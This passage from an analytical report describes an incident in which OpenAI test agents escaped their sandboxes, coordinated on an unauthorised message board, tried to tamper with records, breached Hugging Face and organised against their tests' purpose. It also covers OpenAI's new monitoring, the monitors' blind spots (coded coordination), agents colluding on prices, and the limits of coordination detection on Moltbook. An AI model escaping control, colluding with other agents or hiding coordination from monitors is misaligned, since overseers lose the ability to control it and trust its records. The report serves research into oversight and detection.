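The package store was also an imperfect record. OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to edit or delete them. Wijk and colleagues found failed attempts to tamper with the messages and think it unlikely that the agents changed much, but they cannot be certain. Some agents also communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that passed through the package store.

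Wijk and colleagues found that each name on the board usually belonged to one agent. On 13 July, however, an agent accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an action nobody had intended. Agents then began signing important messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for this. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### What the investigators could not check

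Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The account of the warnings in May and June therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The investigators also did not assess how OpenAI responded to those warnings or whether its planned changes would work.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside investigators' report. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. They also acknowledge that wanting companies to invite outside investigators in future influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their findings.

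The amount of material was a more serious problem, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The investigators used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading, with about $400,000 in computing credit from OpenAI. These agents made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two data sets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying.

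GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the two models in the attack and made up about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but are not confident they would have noticed. Anyone who uses AI agents to search the logs of a large population will face the same risk of undetected lies.

### OpenAI's changes and later evidence

OpenAI is tightening its sandboxes and expanding its monitoring of agents' written reasoning, aiming to cover every run in which a model can use tools. It wants to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they should pause the run. OpenAI is also building tools that could stop all runs of a particular test or type of agent at once.

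The company plans to make unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs a reason to escalate an incident. This rule might have changed the decision on 27 June. However, most of the new monitoring examines one agent's reasoning and actions at a time. That suits agents that openly describe what they are doing, as these did, but it could miss agents that use a code or don't mention their coordination.

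OpenAI has since tested the new system on records of the attack. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after agents escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The system first uses probes on the model's internal activity, as in the experiments described earlier. Other models then review the agent's reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents can read the whole transcript.

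This result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the system after studying the attack, and replaying one known incident cannot show how often it would interrupt harmless runs. A case in September was a better test because nobody knew the outcome in advance. The system detected within 15 minutes that a model in training had reached the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The alert concerned a single model's escape, so it is not evidence that the system can detect coordination.

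The July agents were also unusual because OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products, and most of the agents ran on a research model it never intended to release. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its normal product software and instructions could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times less likely. But Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards.

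In this incident, OpenAI could stop every test itself, but nobody could have stopped them all at once if the agents had belonged to many companies.

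## How far does the experience with human accounts carry over to AI agents?

OpenAI ran all the agents in the July incident, but on an open platform, agents would work for thousands of different people and companies, much as social media accounts do. The methods that platforms developed for those accounts assume that honest users act independently, that coordinated accounts repeat content, that accounts take effort to create and keep, that a single platform can observe enough of their activity, and that a group that lies about its identity deserves suspicion. These assumptions were only roughly true of people. For AI agents, the assumption that honest users act independently is the most doubtful, and it matters most because every similarity network relies on it.

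### Agents can act alike without any contact

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a motto about success and wealth, two Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

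For comparison, randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that this baseline is too low, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, a language and a format, whoever writes them. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they paired those that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8.

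Some unexplained similarity remains, because the original same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Nobody knows whether people's answers would be less similar, since neither team has a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one from crowd workers but suspected that language models had written most of the answers. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the random pairs as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

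Both kinds of similarity can set off a false alarm for a monitor, because both arise without contact between agents. This problem is separate from the dispute over whether language models narrow human creativity. Suppose a platform flags two posts as suspiciously alike if their similarity score is above 0.8, as it is for only 0.05% of pairs of unrelated answers. If 1,000 agents respond to the same request, they form 499,500 pairs, and the platform would expect about 250 to exceed the threshold by chance. But about 100,000 would exceed it, even if the two answers in every pair expressed different ideas.

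Schaeffer and colleagues also report that two answers to different requests had a median similarity of 0.111 if one model wrote both and 0.109 if different models did. By this measure, sharing a model adds almost no similarity unless the agents also share a task. For a monitor, honest agents that do the same job are therefore a better comparison group than honest agents that only run on the same model.

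### Why rare matches can mislead

Agents that take actions also make the same choices. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents on one model started building a computer game at the same moment. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate working copy of the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents in Anthropic's experiments could often talk to each other, so contact is harder to rule out in these examples than in the separate answers that Jiang and colleagues collected. Anthropic attributes the matches to the agents' shared model, software and context.

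TF-IDF, the weighting that researchers use to discount popular items on social media, would make this worse. On a code-hosting site with 100,000 agents, a branch name that only 18 of them use has a weight of ln(100,000/18), or 8.6, while a name that half of them use has a weight of 0.7. Treating a rare match as strong evidence of a link is reasonable for people, but a rare match between agents may be the answer that one model tends to give to an unusual task.

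Such agents can also do damage together without planning it. When Anthropic asked agents to run jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate, the agents installed programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. One run had 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117, and from outside it would have looked like an organised attack.

In another experiment, three to eight sellers' agents had identical costs and instructions to maximise their own profits. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too, and it may be, but copies of one model with the same costs and list could also arrive at the same price separately.

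Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude. Prompts can also affect how much agents vary. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics. With a plain request, 48% of the classifiable answers used the most common idea. The share fell to about 35% when they told the models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid whatever most models would say. How similar honest agents look therefore depends partly on prompts that a platform cannot see.

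A better statistical baseline solves part of the problem. Researchers studying human accounts long lacked a good description of how unconnected accounts behave, and *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (2026) offers one. The method shuffles the network that links accounts to their activities and uses the result to give each similarity a p-value, which is better than an arbitrary cut-off. It can also combine weak evidence from several behavioural traces. However, a shuffled network represents accounts that choose independently. A very small p-value would rule out chance as the reason for 18 identical branch names, but the explanation could still be coordination or a shared model.

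A platform could instead shuffle activity only among agents that have the same model and task. Every shuffle of the 30 game builders' branch names would still contain 18 identical ones, so the match would no longer look surprising. To do this, the platform would need to know each agent's model and at least roughly what its principal asked it to do. An agent identifier may include the model but would rarely include the task.

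### Will a campaign's agents repeat themselves?

Many human-run campaigns are easy to find because their operators copy and paste. In January 2026, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argued in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy forum in *Science*, that AI agents remove this weakness because each can word the same message differently, which defeats older detectors that look for repeated content. They propose new detectors aimed at the coordination itself, and an observatory to gather evidence about such campaigns. One of them, Filippo Menczer, also helped develop the similarity-network method of Pacheco and colleagues.

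A simulation gives some idea of what an automated campaign might look like. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a social network like Twitter with 50 agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B. Ten of the agents worked for a campaign and 40 played ordinary users, according to an earlier version of the paper (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025). The campaign's agents had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The ordinary agents had profiles drawn from real Twitter users, and half of these agents opposed the campaign's views.

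The researchers ran the 50-round simulation ten times in each of three conditions. In the first, each campaign agent knew the goal but not who else was working towards it. In the second, its prompt also named its teammates. In the third, the campaign's agents also met in private every five rounds to review their results. Each agent made three recommendations, and a separate agent sent the five most popular back to all of them.

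| Average | Goal only | Named teammates | Joint planning | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' reposts that came from teammates | 83% | 96% | 95% | |
| Density (share of possible links within the group that existed) | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.45 to 0.47 |
| Similarity of the text of posts | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.61 to 0.64 |
| Similarity of the posts they chose to repost | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

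The campaign's agents wrote more alike than the ordinary agents, and even more alike when they planned together, whereas the policy forum predicts that such agents will vary their text. However, nobody had asked them to avoid detection, and the simulated platform never suspended an account. The result shows what a careless campaign looks like but leaves open whether agents could hide if their operator wanted them to.

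The last row of the table uses the same kind of calculation as the similarity networks described earlier. The campaign's average was 0.24 higher than that of ordinary agents when its agents planned together, and 0.16 higher when they knew only the goal. Two thirds of the difference was therefore present even when the agents did not know they had teammates. A similarity network might therefore help a platform detect a campaign whose agents never exchange a message.

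A platform might also mistake independent agents for coordinated ones. If ten supporters each ask their own agent to promote the same candidate, the agents might repost much the same things without coordinating, as ten agents with the same instruction from one hidden operator would be. The simulation had no such group of independent supporters, and Orlando and colleagues did not test a detector on their data, so the results do not show how often a platform would confuse the two.

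Orlando and colleagues also ran a larger simulation with 500 agents, 100 of them in the campaign. The density within the campaign was below 0.05 in every condition, partly because each agent had only a 4% chance of acting in any round. The similarity of reposts was 0.28, 0.32 and 0.40, slightly higher than in the small simulation. If that pattern holds, comparing what agents share will work better in large populations than looking for agents that interact directly.

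The paper claims that agents coordinate almost as well when they are only told who their teammates are as when they plan together. But the prompt in that condition also ordered the agents to coordinate actively with their teammates and added that "Coordination is not optional". The agents followed this order well without holding planning meetings. The experiment did not test whether they would have organised themselves if they had only seen a list of names.

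A real case fits the policy forum's warning better. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) studied the first two weeks of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about 32% of the 405,707 in that part of the analysis. The average similarity between two comments by the same account was 0.16 for these four, compared with 0.26 for a typical account. A detector that looked for repeated text would have ranked these four among the less suspicious accounts.

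The timing of their comments exposed the four accounts. At least two of them commented on each of 877 posts, typically 12 seconds apart. Almost all of their comments with a readable date appeared on one day, 5 February. Li infers that one person ran all four, although the varied text is also consistent with several operators. Random delays would have hidden the 12-second gaps, but not the volume of about 118,000 comments from four accounts in a day.

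### Agents are cheap to create and easy to abandon

Moltbook claimed to have 1.5 million agents. Researchers at Wiz, a security company, found an unsecured database showing that these agents belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 agents each. A person could register more with a simple program. People also run fake accounts in bulk on ordinary social networks, but the operators of those networks can usually assume that setting up 88 accounts took somebody work.

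Of 629 agents that Li first classified as posting on a regular schedule, 474 posted nothing in the following period. Li's method needs at least five posts from an agent, so it could classify only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents in the data. Similarity networks also tend to miss agents that post little, because researchers usually discard accounts with little activity. This step would remove an entire campaign if an operator had 10,000 agents that each posted one link and then disappeared.

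Labeling individual agents would not fix this because, as Anthropic points out, anyone can copy an agent together with its context. The platform would need to tie labels to principals.

Some of the evidence that exposes coordinated human accounts is also available for AI agents. Registering thousands of agents leaves creation times, payment records and often a series of similar names. Running them also costs money. Orlando and colleagues found that smaller models often failed to produce sensible campaign posts, so an operator who wants convincing agents has to pay for better models.

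### An agent's trail crosses many services

A social network can find a human-run campaign because much of the campaign happens there, although some campaigns use several platforms. Agents, however, routinely move between services in their ordinary work, and a single errand may involve a search engine, an email account and three shops.

In the OpenAI incident and on the German-language wiki, agents talked on a service whose operators had no reason to look for coordination, but did much of their work elsewhere. To detect the coordination, the operators of each service would have had to recognise the small part of the pattern that occurred there.

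In one respect, hidden coordination is easier to detect among AI agents than among people, because a deployer can log most of what its agent does across all the services it uses. No company has such a record of a person.

### Lying about identity is a poor test of guilt

When platforms remove a network for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, its false identities are a large part of the case against it. But AI agents can collude without false identities, as the three road builders' agents could with valid identifiers.

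The test also flags agents that are not coordinating. Many people will let an assistant write emails or posts in their name, and readers may believe that a person wrote them. That may break a platform's disclosure rules, but it is not evidence that the assistant is working with other people's assistants.

People could also pose as agents on Moltbook, a site that was supposed to exclude people. According to a 404 Media investigation that Li cites, a security hole let them post as any agent. A rule against pretending to be human would not have covered this.

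A more suitable test is whether the people responsible for the agents (their principals), or the people affected by them, knew about the coordination and agreed to it. This is harder to check, because a platform has to ask the principals and some of them will lie. But the person who runs a network of fake accounts is the culprit, whereas a company whose agent has joined an unauthorised scheme may be its first victim. Such a company may willingly hand over the logs, and a platform that bans it at once loses that help.

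### What researchers found on Moltbook

Several teams have looked for coordinated groups on Moltbook. All of them found some, but the numbers depend heavily on the definition.

*MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) covers 30 days of activity by 11,874 agents. It counts a coordination episode when at least five agents commented on or upvoted the same item within ten minutes, and reports 5,479 such episodes on posts. The typical episode involved about nine agents and lasted four minutes. Changing the minimum number of agents and the time limit gave counts from 2,058 to 7,485.

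Popular posts can meet this definition by accident. Suppose unconnected agents leave 30 comments on a new post in its first hour, at random moments. Any ten-minute period has a 58% chance of containing at least five comments, and at least one of the hour's six ten-minute periods must contain five or more. Moltbook's design makes such crowding likely. The software behind most of the agents prompts them to check the site every few hours, and Li found that 86% of first contacts between two agents came through new posts with few upvotes. If 10,000 agents each check the site every four hours at random times, about 420 will do so in any ten minutes and may see the same new posts.

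Mukherjee and colleagues also report that posts with an episode received about six times as much engagement in their first five days as similar posts without one. Part of this difference follows from the definition, since the five quick comments or upvotes that make up an episode are themselves early engagement. When the researchers left out activity linked to the platform's own maintenance accounts, the number of coordinated posts in the comparison fell from 5,479 to 2,375. More than half of the apparent cases had involved accounts with an innocent reason to act together. The researchers used spam flags to label suspicious activity and say that nobody has checked these labels.

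A stricter rule gives very different results. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) classed an agent as a "puppet", meaning a coordinated inauthentic account, if the agent showed any of four signs.

| Sign | Agents flagged |
|---|---|
| More than 847 posts in three months | 410 |
| At least three posts in a row less than a second apart | 98,504 |
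| Posts nearly identical to others by the same agent or group | 80,960 |
| More than ten agents posting in one thread within five seconds | 27 |

Together the four signs flagged 115,232 of 174,458 agents, or 66%. Almost all were flagged by the second and third signs, which an agent can show while acting alone. Posting three times in a second is suspicious for a person, but on a network for AI agents it shows only that software is posting. The one sign that requires many agents to act together flagged 27 agents, about 1 in 6,500. In a manual check of 200 flagged agents, 94% had been flagged correctly. However, it is easier to confirm from an agent's posts that it repeats itself than to discover who controls it.

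### Agents, or the people directing them?

*The Moltbook Illusion* tries to separate agents that acted on their own from agents whose owners told them what to post. Because the agents' software wakes them on a schedule, Li expected independent agents to post at regular intervals. The paper measures regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same mean, give 1.3.

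Li treated agents below 0.5 as autonomous and agents above 1 as under human influence. Of the agents with enough posts, 15% fell in the first group, 55% in the second and 30% in between. Li also traced six topics that had made headlines, including claims of consciousness and an invented religion about crustaceans. None started with an agent in the autonomous group.

The classification can be unreliable. An agent may wake on schedule but often have nothing to post. If it posts at a randomly chosen quarter of its wake-ups, its coefficient is 0.87, which puts it in the middle group even though nobody has interfered with it. A person can also write a simple program that posts exactly every hour, and Li's method would classify the program as autonomous.

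Li supports the method mainly with a natural experiment, in which Moltbook went offline for 44 hours and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li reports that agents under human influence returned first, because 88% of the agents that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. Elsewhere, Li contradicts this by attributing a rise in autonomous activity after the restart to scheduled agents that needed no reconnection and came back before human operators did. The timing groups also showed no relation to promotional content or to the owners' Twitter profiles. Li takes this to mean that the three measure different things, but we would also expect this result if timing were a poor guide to human influence.

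Other evidence still suggests that people were behind much of the coordination. Ownership records show that thousands of people each had many agents, and the flood of comments on 5 February looks like the work of a script. *When Agents Talk* (2026) documents further campaigns that could produce thousands of posts in minutes. Mukherjee and colleagues link the ten agents whose posts drew the most discussion to a single X account. One person may have owned them all, or the ownership data may contain an error. None of these studies shows agents on Moltbook organising against their owners' wishes, whereas the OpenAI agents did organise against the purpose of their tests.

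### What to keep and what to rebuild

Optimists can point to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which covers more than 4 million Moltbook posts and 19 million comments. It found many of the statistical regularities of human communities, along with some distinctive patterns. If agents behave enough like people, platforms might keep their existing tools and change only the settings. It is also encouraging that an old technique detected the flood of comments. Li compared timing as well as text, just as researchers combine several traces when they study human accounts.

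A sceptic would answer that regularities across a whole population are weak evidence that a detector can tell one group of agents from another. The flood was also an easy case, because its volume alone was suspicious. A few hundred agents that do the same job for different people would be a harder case, because a tool built for human accounts could flag agents that have never been in contact with each other.

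Platforms can still compare several traces, look at groups instead of single accounts, and investigate before they act. The rest of the method needs more than new settings. Platforms have to take the baseline from agents with the same model and task, count principals instead of accounts, and check whether the people concerned knew about the coordination, since the presence or absence of a false identity proves little.
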